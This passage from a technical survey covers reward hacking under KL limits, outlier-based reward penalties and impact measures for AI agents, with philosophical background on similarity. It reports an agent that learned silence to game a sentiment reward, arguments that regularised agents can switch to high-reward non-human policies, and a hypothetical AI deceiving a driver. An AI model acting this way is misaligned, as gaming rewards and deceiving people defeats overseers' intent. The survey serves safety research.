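Cohen and colleagues argue that this gets worse in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with less weight on those that need longer programs to express. For any hypothesis that fits the records so far, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If describing the event and the policy adds D bits to the program, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the first, because both predict the records so far equally well.

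Once the event occurs, an agent can therefore follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence of about D bits. When D is small, only a tight limit on the total divergence would prevent this. The policy might be one that the people would never follow.

More training data hardly helps, because the agent only has to wait for an event that is both new and simple to describe. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training. Simplicity also depends on representation, since a program's length depends on the language it is written in. However, changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount.

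### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model, since real models are not ideal imitators. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, which predicts text, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

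The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per episode, measured against the base model. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into an episode. With 10 nats, the agent often stayed silent but couldn't ensure that the student did too.

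In both cases, the agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few lines. After several silences, the base model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. A divergence of 10 nats is roughly enough to make an outcome 22,000 times as likely. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model that imitated them.

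In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. These ratings are a rough measure, but the difference is large and easy to see in the transcripts.

Averaging the KL divergence over tokens would have hidden much of this, because 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token. When the researchers made the episodes longer without raising the budget, the per-token average fell, but the share of silences stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They recommend that developers monitor the total KL divergence instead.

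The experiment confirms that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, but it does not test every step of the theory. The theorem relies on high-reward policies being simple because a short program can search for them, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward.

Total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others, would be a worse measure than KL divergence. Moving 5% of the probability to an action adds the same distance whether the operators take that action often or never. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited by total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that maximise its score, even if the base policy copies the operators perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything that the base policy never does.

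Their own remedy is a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of the operators give these probabilities:

| Model | Gate at 40% | Gate at 60% | Gate at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

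The last row adds up to 0.80, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.20. If one of the three models is correct, no action has a higher probability in the last row than the operators give it, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the operators. The same would be true of a quantilizer's cap of 1/q on each action. Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to build such an imitator for language models. They also accept that it would prevent an agent from finding some good but unfamiliar solutions.

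### Outliers in a learned feature space

A penalty based on a text's probability also penalizes a harmless rewording if the base model would rarely have chosen those words. Other work measures improbability in a smaller set of features that a reward model has learned. *InfoRM* (2024) found that answers that exploited the reward tended to be outliers in this kind of feature space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalizes such outliers.

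An ordinary reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, but it can learn to rely on features that are irrelevant to quality, such as length. InfoRM adds an information bottleneck, which makes the model compress each answer into a list of numbers called its latent representation. Training rewards the model for keeping information that helps predict people's preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else about the answer.

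Miao and colleagues use answers from the language model before reinforcement learning as the reference distribution. They compute the mean and covariance of these answers in the latent space, measure each new answer's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, and subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward. To identify answers that exploited the reward, they gave GPT-4 a list of common signs, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Across four language models and fifteen sets of prompts, the answers GPT-4 flagged were much further from the mean than the others.

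They also convert distances into probabilities. If the latent features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a known distribution that depends only on the number of features. An answer counts as an outlier if the probability of a distance at least as large is below 1%. The cut-off is a distance of 3.6 with four features and 11.7 with 100. The share of outliers among the trained model's answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking appeared, so developers could use this share to decide when to stop training.

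The table shows the penalty's results for one language model, Llama2-7B, with GPT-4 comparing the answers. All three versions used the InfoRM reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Prompts | Wins and losses against no penalty | Wins and losses against a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2% and 24.2% | 57.0% and 13.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6% and 27.6% | 40.6% and 18.6% |
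| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2% and 16.3% | 30.0% and 24.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3% and 18.1% | 31.5% and 27.3% |

On the first two sets of prompts, which mostly test helpfulness, the new penalty performed about as well as no penalty, while the KL penalty performed clearly worse. On the last two, which test whether the model avoids harm, the new penalty clearly beat no penalty but only narrowly beat KL. This fits the researchers' explanation that KL prevents reward hacking but also restricts useful changes in wording. GPT-4 both flagged the hacked answers and judged the comparisons, so anything it consistently misses would affect both results.

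The method depends heavily on the feature space. In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. The metric also mattered. In InfoRM's space, hacked and normal answers largely overlapped in straight-line distance, and the angles between representations were all close to zero. Straight-line distance had worked better for Li and colleagues' image network.

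Before testing for outliers, Miao and colleagues also adjust the representations in two ways that affect how many outliers they find. They apply a mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and they drop reference answers that are too far from the rest so that the remainder look closer to normally distributed. Dropping these answers narrows the reference distribution, which pushes more new answers past the 1% cut-off.

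The bottleneck keeps only what helps predict the preferences in its training data. Discarding the rest is useful when it removes the effect of an answer's length, but it could also remove a difference that matters. If the people who compared answers couldn't tell a convincing false claim from a true one, their preferences wouldn't train the reward model to represent the difference, and an answer full of such false claims could have the same latent representation as an honest one.

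## How impact measures depend on the description of the world

An impact measure, like a reward model, can detect only the differences that appear in its description of the world. The main proposals compare features of the world, the states an agent can still reach, or how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

### Distance over chosen features

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with the problem that everything an AI does or fails to do has a physical impact. If the atoms that make up the US president were slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, a full physical description would include the difference, even though it matters little.

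Armstrong and Levinstein propose coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on every variable in a long list used to compare probabilities. One of their suggested variables is the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter.

The variables have to be coarse enough to ignore the positions of atoms, but so numerous and varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. A variable can be useful even if nobody cares about it, such as the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io. With ten ranges for each variable, six variables give a million cells and a hundred give 10¹⁰⁰. Armstrong and Levinstein expect harmful loopholes to become harder to find as variables are added, because a plan has to leave all of them undisturbed at once. The penalty must also work before an AI gains control of the world, because they accept that an AI already in control could set every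 variable to any value.

The variables used to describe the world don't need exact definitions. For example, the closing prices of a stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but it would still make sense to compare the signal when the AI is on with the signal when it is off. The designer therefore doesn't have to define a stock exchange. However, an AI could close the exchange and feed the expected numbers into the wire, and this variable would show no change.

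Naiff and Goel repeat an argument that a designer can't avoid choosing variables by describing the world in terms of large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. If an AI's actions slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits differed noticeably in a billion years, the impact measured by mass displaced would be far larger than that of killing every human. Moving the Earth one millimetre gives the same product of mass and distance as moving 8 billion people, at 60 kilograms each, about 12 million kilometres.

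### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues give an example with a single feature. An AI runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for production. Its penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle. The AI can choose between reactions, some of which produce harmless waste such as oxygen.

Suppose two reactions both earn a reward of 100 a day, and the penalty is λ for each tonne of waste.

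| Choice | Toxic waste | Oxygen | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 9 tonnes | 1 tonne | 100 − 10λ |
| Reaction B | 0 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 100 − 50λ |
| Plant idle | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes | 0 |

Reaction A scores highest when λ is between 0 and 10, and leaving the plant idle scores highest when λ is above 10. No positive λ makes the AI choose reaction B, the harmless one. If the designer recorded only the toxic waste, reaction B would score highest at every positive λ.

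That correction requires the designer to know which products are toxic, but in the original example the possible reactions are unknown in advance. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a deviation measure has to include some notion of how good or bad a change is. They add that a penalty on all change also discourages improvements, such as a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### Other ways to compare worlds

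Even with fixed features, a penalty can depend on how finely the designer divides time. Suppose the program holds the river 0.3 metres from its baseline for ten days, and the designer adds up the deviation at every reading. The total is 3 with daily readings and 72 with hourly ones. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that avoids this by charging, at each step, the discounted next deviation minus the current one:

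γ × d(next state) − d(current state)

Most of these terms cancel when we sum them with discounting. If the deviation starts at zero, the total after T steps is γᵀ times the final deviation. If discounting is negligible, this total is 0.3 with either set of readings. But the penalty doesn't count changes in the recorded features that disappear before the end.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider ways to avoid a fixed list of variables. One measures how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been active. An ideal investigator receives randomly chosen pieces of data from, say, fifty years later, until the data favour one answer, active or not, by about ten to one. If the investigator needs most of the data, the AI's impact was low.

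The result depends on what counts as a piece of data. Suppose only the death of the fish reveals the AI, and one of the record's 1,000 entries mentions it. The investigator has to read half the record to have an even chance of finding that entry. If 100 entries mention the death, reading 0.7% of the record gives the same chance.

Another proposal is to compare general properties of the two distributions over future worlds, such as their variance or their peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that these properties depend on a metric over worlds, and they hope that many natural metrics will give similar answers. But raw counts and logarithms are both natural for animal populations, and they gave different answers for the fish and the algae earlier.

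### Relative reachability

An irreversible change removes possibilities, whatever its physical size. An impact measure could therefore be based on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty to any change the agent can't undo, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps to y and γ is a discount factor. Without discounting, it is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. The deviation measure is

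d(s_t ; b_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(b_t ; s) − R(s_t ; s), 0 )

where s_t is the actual state, b_t is the baseline, and the sum covers all |S| states s. Without discounting, in a world with no chance events, this is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

The formula gives every state equal weight, so its result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. For example, a room might contain one vase, which the agent can break but not repair. If the only states are "intact" and "broken", breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable. If the designer instead distinguishes 98 arrangements of the fragments, there are 99 states, and the agent could have produced any of the 98 arrangements by breaking the vase in the right way.

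| Description | States lost by breaking the vase | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Intact or broken | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 98 arrangements, and the agent can move the fragments freely | 1 of 99 | 0.01 |
| 98 arrangements, and the agent can't move the fragments | 98 of 99 | 0.99 |

Whether the agent can move the fragments has no effect on the penalty in the two-state description but changes it by a factor of 98 in the finer description.

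The measure can also lose much of the sensitivity to magnitude that motivated it. Suppose there are 100 vases. If the description records each one separately, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and every broken vase halves the number the agent can reach. If it records only how many vases are intact, there are 101 states, and every broken vase makes just one more of them unreachable.

| Vases broken | Penalty, each vase recorded separately | Penalty, only the number recorded |
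|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.99 |

In the detailed description, an agent that has broken ten vases can break the other ninety for less than 0.001.

Adding some details to the state doesn't change the penalty. If the room also has a lamp with ten settings that the agent can always change, there are ten times as many states, but breaking a single vase still loses half of them. Adding the date does change the penalty, because the agent can't go back to earlier days. If the state includes the vase and one of 100 dates, breaking the vase on day 50 loses 51 of 200 states, for a penalty of 0.26, while breaking it on day 90 loses only 11, for a penalty of 0.06.

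### Weights on states

Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others. As future work, they suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Weights solve part of the vase problem. Suppose "intact" has a weight of 0.5 and the 98 arrangements share the other 0.5. If the agent can move the fragments, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5, as in the two-state description. If it can't, it also loses access to 97 of the arrangements, and the penalty is 0.995. To get 0.5 in both cases, the designer can either give the arrangements no weight, which assumes that nobody cares how the fragments lie, or merge them back into one state.

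People couldn't rate the states one by one either, because even a hundred vases have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Whatever learns the weights therefore has to generalise from a few ratings, using features of the states. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest calculating reachability for a limited set of representative states, which would make the calculation practical but require someone to choose the set.

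### The effect of the action space

Relative reachability is related to empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its future as the most information its actions can carry about later states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding".

In a world without chance events, an agent's empowerment over a fixed number of actions is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach with them. If the reservoir program can choose any of 101 gate settings directly, its one-action empowerment over the gate is log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. If it can only move the gate up or down one point or leave it alone, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.

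Discounted relative reachability also depends on how many actions it takes to restore a state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gate setting that the program can restore with one command has a reachability of 0.99. If restoring the same setting takes 60 one-point moves, its reachability is 0.55, so moving the gate looks much harder to undo.

Empowerment also does not distinguish between different sets of reachable states that give the agent the same number of options. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys the sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent may have as many options as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could be zero. Relative reachability, however, counts the loss of every state that contains the sushi.

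### Attainable utility preservation

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested choosing a large set of utility functions, which assign values to outcomes, and checking that the AI's presence makes little expected difference to any of them. Attainable utility preservation takes a related approach, but asks how well the agent itself could pursue a set of other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, one for each goal. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward of that kind that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Turner and colleagues define

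penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. They divide this by a scale,

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

and subtract λ times the result from the task reward. Using absolute values means that the agent is penalised for gaining abilities as well as losing them.

The scale is there because the units of a reward are arbitrary. Multiplying a reward by 100, or adding a constant to it at every step of an endless task, doesn't change which policy is best for it. Dividing by the scale removes the effect of multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number, but not of changing only one or adding a constant.

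Suppose there are two goals, each with an attainable value of 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action reduces the first to 5.

| Auxiliary rewards | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|
| As given | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| First reward multiplied by 100 | 500/1,010 = 0.50 |
| Second reward multiplied by 100 | 5/1,010 = 0.005 |
| 1 added to both rewards at every step, with γ = 0.99 | 5/220 = 0.02 |

An agent pursuing either goal would behave identically in every row. Turner and colleagues claim only that the result is roughly unaffected by the size of the rewards. They also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which would cancel the added constant but not a change in the relative size of the two rewards.

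### Turner's argument against world state

Alexander Turner argues for this approach in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a 2019 forum post. He thinks researchers went wrong by asking which things are impactful, then substituting the easier question of how different two states of the world are. He asks instead why people find things impactful, and answers that an event feels impactful when it changes how well people can get what they want.

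Physical distance seems to be the wrong measure of impact. Turner lists failing a critical test, losing one's sight and being locked in a room, all of which can ruin someone's plans while leaving nearly every object in the world as it was. A commenter gives the opposite example of moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri, which is about 100 million times as far away. This would be an enormous physical change, but the owner's prospects would stay the same because the money is out of reach in both places.

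By the same argument, the death of the last two female fish matters more than a large but temporary bloom of algae. The deaths make it impossible to have the fish in the river in twenty years, whereas the bloom barely affects later goals for the river. A designer could get the right answer from a feature distance by weighting female fish heavily. But a good reason for those weights would be that female fish determine what people can achieve later, so the designer might as well measure that directly.

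This approach is also robust to changes of description. Relabeling every state leaves every attainable value the same, as long as the goals are carried over to the new labels. Splitting a state into several also makes no difference if the goal treats the new states alike. For example, if the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the vase is intact, breaking the vase changes the attainable value of that reward by the same amount whether the description has two states or 99.

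Turner writes that the description has to represent the things the person cares about and can't be ridiculous, as it would be if it treated everything as a single state. He also accepts that some physical difference is necessary, but not sufficient, for an event to matter.

Commenters said it would be difficult to use this account to build a safe agent. One pointed out that an AI would need to understand human values in detail to know which events matter to people. Another asked whether the AI should protect what people can achieve or what they believe they can achieve. Protecting beliefs would reward deception. For example, if a driver is about to notice a cliff ahead, an AI could distract them to keep their estimate of their own prospects from falling. Turner agreed that the formal theory wasn't ready to serve as an AI's objective, and said the post explains why people find things impactful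 rather than what to build.

His proposed penalty uses the agent's own attainable values, so it doesn't require knowing people's. A commenter suggested that errors in the auxiliary goals should also do less damage than errors in the main objective. This is plausible, because the agent only has to preserve its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals and never tries to maximise them.

### The SafeLife experiment

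Turner and colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds. They gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1 and repeated this to create a set of auxiliary goals. In a world where the agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, five random goals were enough to prevent the agent from doing so.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for this approach, so *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used a learned encoding instead. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture and then tries to rebuild it. Their network compressed each picture into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty,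 as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The agent earned task reward for adding grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the researchers scored side effects by how far the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have formed without the agent. For each task, they generated four sets of eight worlds and averaged the results over five training runs per set, except for one set that had three runs.

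The experiment compared the learned encoding with two other penalties. One used attainable utility with a random projection, which multiplies each point in a simplified picture by a random weight and sums the results. The other penalised the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The table shows side effects as a percentage of those caused by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

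| Task | Learned encoding | Random projection | Changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, few green patterns | 28% | Slightly below 100% | Also low |
| Adding cells, more green patterns | 63% | Slightly above 63% | Lower than the encoding |
| Adding cells, with random yellow cells appearing | 39% | 52% | Usually earned no task reward |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About 100% | Much lower than the encoding |

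A penalty on the number of changed cells led to fewer side effects than one based on the learned encoding in two of the four tasks. The researchers explain that, in worlds where little moves without the agent, the number of changed cells closely tracks the score for green cells. The penalty and the score therefore both measured distance over nearly the same features. A designer who already knew that green cells mattered could have penalised changes to them alone.

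Attainable utility had the advantage of interfering less with the task. It barely penalised moving a crate that the agent could move back, while the penalty on changed cells penalised this like any other change. The agent that counted changed cells earned less task reward in all four tasks. In the task with random yellow cells, it mostly wandered about, while the agent using the learned encoding earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward.

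The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, the penalised agent's side effects were just over half of the unpenalised agent's, instead of 28%. The results varied with the randomly generated worlds. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn the task faster, which the researchers could not fully explain.

Describing the world with 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one generally led to more side effects. Using sets of four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked surprisingly badly. Richer encodings gave rewards that were harder to learn, so the agent probably estimated their attainable values less accurately.

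### Choosing the goals

Turner and colleagues describe their penalty as a distance between two lists of features, where each feature is the attainable value of one goal. Naiff and Goel write this penalty in the same notation as Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal. The designer still has to choose the features, but does so by choosing goals instead of physical quantities.

Different goals can reverse the ranking of two actions. The next table gives invented attainable values for three events at the reservoir.

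| Goal | Doing nothing | Silt flush | Overnight shutdown | Dam failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce energy | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Store water for summer | 100 | 70 | 105 | 0 |
| Keep many fish in the river | 100 | 95 | 60 | 10 |
| Catch fish | 100 | 95 | 70 | 10 |

With the energy and water goals, the penalty divided by the scale is 0.25 for the flush and 0.025 for the shutdown. With the two fish goals, it is 0.05 for the flush and 0.35 for the shutdown. With all four goals, it is 0.15 for the flush and 0.19 for the shutdown. If the designer then adds an irrigation goal, whose attainable values match those for stored water, the figures become 0.18 and 0.16, so the flush is again the more extreme action.

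Choosing goals at random doesn't remove the dependence on description, because someone has to decide what to assign the random rewards to. In the room with one vase, if every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the best the agent can do in the long run is stay in the reachable state with the highest reward. If the only states are "intact" and "broken", that reward averages 2/3 before the vase breaks and 1/2 afterwards, a loss of 0.17. With 98 arrangements of movable fragments, the average falls from 99/100 to 98/99, a loss of only 0.0001. With the same 98 arrangements but fragments that can't be moved, the loss is 0.49. Relative reachability varied in the same way.

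The best reply is that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. The dam failure has a penalty of at least 0.9 with every set of goals in the reservoir table, far more than either of the other events. The SafeLife researchers suspect that a single auxiliary reward worked because of a similar correlation, in which destroying a pattern reduces the best achievable value for many different goals. This suggests that the choice of goals matters least for disasters that disable the agent or give it much more power, because those change its ability to do almost anything. It matters more for damage like the fish deaths, which affects only a few goals. In SafeLife, the learned encoding and the random projection gave clearly different results on some tasks.

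The designer also has to decide whose abilities count. If the program kills the fish but none of its auxiliary goals involve them, its own attainable values stay the same, however much the anglers lose. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can also get round a limit on gaining power by creating a second agent that acts independently. The penalty covers only what the first agent can achieve. Creating a second agent doesn't get round a penalty on losing abilities, because the first agent still loses them.

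### Air molecules

People don't care about most physical features of the world, so most goals drawn at random from a detailed physical description would concern things like the positions of air molecules. Suppose a description has 1,000 independent, equally variable features, and people care about four of them. If a reward is a sum of all the features with random weights of similar size, those four account for about 0.4% of its variation. Changes that nobody would notice could dominate an impact measure built on such rewards.

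This problem affects attainable utility measures less than it affects direct distances between states. If an agent can't control where the air molecules go, opening a window moves them but hardly changes how well the agent could arrange them. Goals about air would add little to the penalty, though they would still dilute it by increasing the scale it is divided by. The problem grows as the agent gains control over such details.

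Limiting what the agent perceives may also help. An agent that can't detect individual molecules treats all their arrangements as the same state, as people do. One commenter on Turner's post argued that any useful agent would have to represent the world this way, giving no weight to the air it displaces as it moves. But the agent could then miss details that are vital to people because they are irrelevant to its task. For example, a sensor too crude to register air molecules might also miss a poisonous gas.

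Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers will keep control over how coarse an AI's features are, because a more advanced AI might change its own features to predict consequences better. They argue that limiting the AI's predictions to prevent this would be unwise, since an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worried that if an AI modified how it processes its inputs, this could change what a carelessly defined penalty measures.

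The designer could keep a fixed list of features for the penalty and let the AI use better ones for prediction, but the AI would then have to translate between the two. A commenter on Turner's post gave a human example of how this can go wrong. Landowners' rights once extended upwards "to an indefinite extent", which caused no trouble until aircraft existed. It was then unclear whether flying over a field was trespassing, so people had to revise the old concept to suit their other purposes.

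### Language-model agents

For agents built on language models, even listing the states is impractical. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that gives a number to an action in a given state. The penalty is

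Δ(s, a) = Σ | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The size of a change is therefore how much the overseers' scores change. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, and the designer doesn't need a list of physical features or a model of everything the agent could achieve. But if no overseer's score reflects some kind of damage, the penalty misses it.

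The penalty also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose a coding agent could either delete a small database with no backup or reformat nearly every file in a project, which is easy to undo. One overseer scores actions by how much of the project they touch, and the other by how recoverable the result is. Doing nothing gets a 0 from the first overseer and a 1 from the second.

| Action | Share touched | Recoverability | Penalty | Penalty if the first score runs from 0 to 100 |
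|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Reformat the files | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 90 |

The paper leaves out the scale that Turner and colleagues used, because its method adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs. Adjusting λ can compensate if all the scores are too large or too small, but it can't correct the size of one overseer's scores relative to the other's, because λ multiplies their sum.

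## Whether some representations are better than others for judging change

Changing the features, the units, the goals or the scale of one overseer's scores can change which action looks most extreme. If some descriptions were objectively better than others, a designer could use only those. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such descriptions exist, mostly while asking how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

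### Miller's weather

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) presents an example that David Miller published in 1974. Miller was criticising Pavel Tichý's proposal to measure a theory's distance from the truth by counting the basic facts it gets wrong. The same count can measure how far an outcome is from a baseline.

Suppose the baseline is hot, rainy and windy. Outcome A is cold, rainy and windy, and outcome B is cold, dry and still. Miller called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

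| Outcome | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Changes | Hot | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| A | no | yes | yes | 1 | no | no | no | 3 |
| B | no | no | no | 3 | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Both vocabularies distinguish the same eight kinds of weather, but which outcome counts as the bigger change depends on the vocabulary. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary words or to dismiss the new terms as artificial compounds, because someone who grew up with the new terms could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

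Engineers sometimes have good reason to use compounds of this kind. Suppose the reservoir's operators have ordered the gate open, and it is open. In one alternative they order it shut but it jams open, and in the other it shuts as ordered. If the log records the order and the gate's position, the jam changes one fact and the normal closure changes two. The log could instead record the order and whether the gate obeys. "The gate obeys" means that the gate is open if and only if the operators have ordered it open, so it has the same form as "Minnesotan". With this compound, the jam changes two facts and the closure changes one, which is the more sensible ranking.

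According to Eyre's *Corroboration and uncertainty* (2024), Miller extended the argument to measured quantities in 1975, suggesting that some change of variables could always reverse which of two predictions is more accurate. For example, suppose one plan raises a river by a metre and leaves a nearby canal alone, while another raises both by a metre. Their straight-line distances from the baseline are 1 and 1.41. If an engineer instead records the river level and the difference between the two levels, the distances become 1.41 and 1.

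Eyre replies that the reversal depends on treating measurements and predictions as exact. With realistic uncertainty, the ranking stays the same in at least some important cases. Suppose each gauge has an independent error of 0.1 metres. An error in the river gauge also affects the recorded difference, and Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by using the covariance of the errors. The two plans are then 10 and 14.1 from the baseline in either set of variables. But if the gauges were ten times as accurate, the same flood would be ten times as far from the baseline. This is reasonable for testing whether a prediction disagrees with an observation, but not for measuring how much a river has changed.

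### Counting every property

Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that counting every property makes any two different things equally similar, so a designer can't avoid choosing among properties by counting them all. People call this the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

In the weather example, a yes-or-no property is any way of sorting the eight possible states into a "yes" group and a "no" group. There are 2⁸, or 256, of these. We can pair each property with the one that gives the opposite answer for outcome A and the same answer for every other state. Exactly one property in each pair distinguishes A from the baseline, so the two states differ on 128 of the 256 properties. The same holds for B, so both outcomes are equally far from the baseline by this count.

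The theorem assumes finitely many properties that all count equally. Unequal weights can break the tie, but someone has to choose them.

Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). In his example of baggage at an airport, a spectator may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman also doubted that counting only important properties could settle the matter, because importance is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest".

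### Natural properties

One reply is that some properties are more natural than others. David Lewis held that a small number of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, account for real similarities between things. The longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. On this view, blue really is more like purple than like yellow, even though anyone can invent respects in which it is not. David Armstrong thought that we would learn from developed science which properties are genuine. Britton argues in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* that Miller's problem needs a metaphysical answer of this kind, about when properties are identical.

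Naturalness may rule out "Minnesotan", but it is little help to a reservoir's designer with harder choices, such as the one between "fish" and "algae", because a definition of either in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long. It also doesn't determine whether the designer should use the number of fish or its logarithm.

Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. Outcome A is one step from the baseline in one vocabulary, but its supposed translation is three steps away in the other. If a possibility's place among its neighbours is part of what it is, the two can't be the same possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the uncomfortable consequence that people with different vocabularies could face the same weather and be unable to compare their theories. The reply is even less useful for judging an agent's effects, because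 renaming the variables in the reservoir's log doesn't change which fish die.

### Causes and predictions

*Verisimilitude* (2013) proposes, roughly, that a model is approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes in a situation. A similar idea gives a reason to prefer a set of variables in which each separate cause changes one variable of its own.

If a cold front can lower the temperature without affecting the rain or the wind, outcome A needs one cause, and outcome B needs two more to stop the rain and the wind. Counting changes in the ordinary vocabulary, but not in Miller's, gives the correct number of causes. At the reservoir, the operators' order and the jam are separate causes, and together they determine the gate's position. The better description therefore records the order and whether the gate responds to it.

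Which variables are better therefore depends on facts about the world. In a region where one weather system always replaces hot, rainy, windy air with cold, dry, still air, outcome B would need only one cause. Outcome A would need that system and two exceptions to its usual effect, so Miller's vocabulary would be better there.

Some variables are more useful than others for predicting change. Physicists can predict how the temperature and pressure of a gas will change without following its molecules, because the remaining details behave almost as if they were random. Similarly, the number of female fish is a better predictor of next year's fish population than the exact position of every fish.

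Neither test shows how much a change matters. Opening the gate counts as one cause whether it kills no fish or all of them, and a variable can predict a lot that nobody cares about. The tests can also give different answers in different places. *Verisimilitude* limits its judgements to models of particular situations and doesn't apply them to general theories.

### Human concerns

For safety, it may be enough to describe the world using the features people care about, whether or not those features are natural in any deeper sense. Turner's argument that events matter through their effects on people's goals is a version of this reply.

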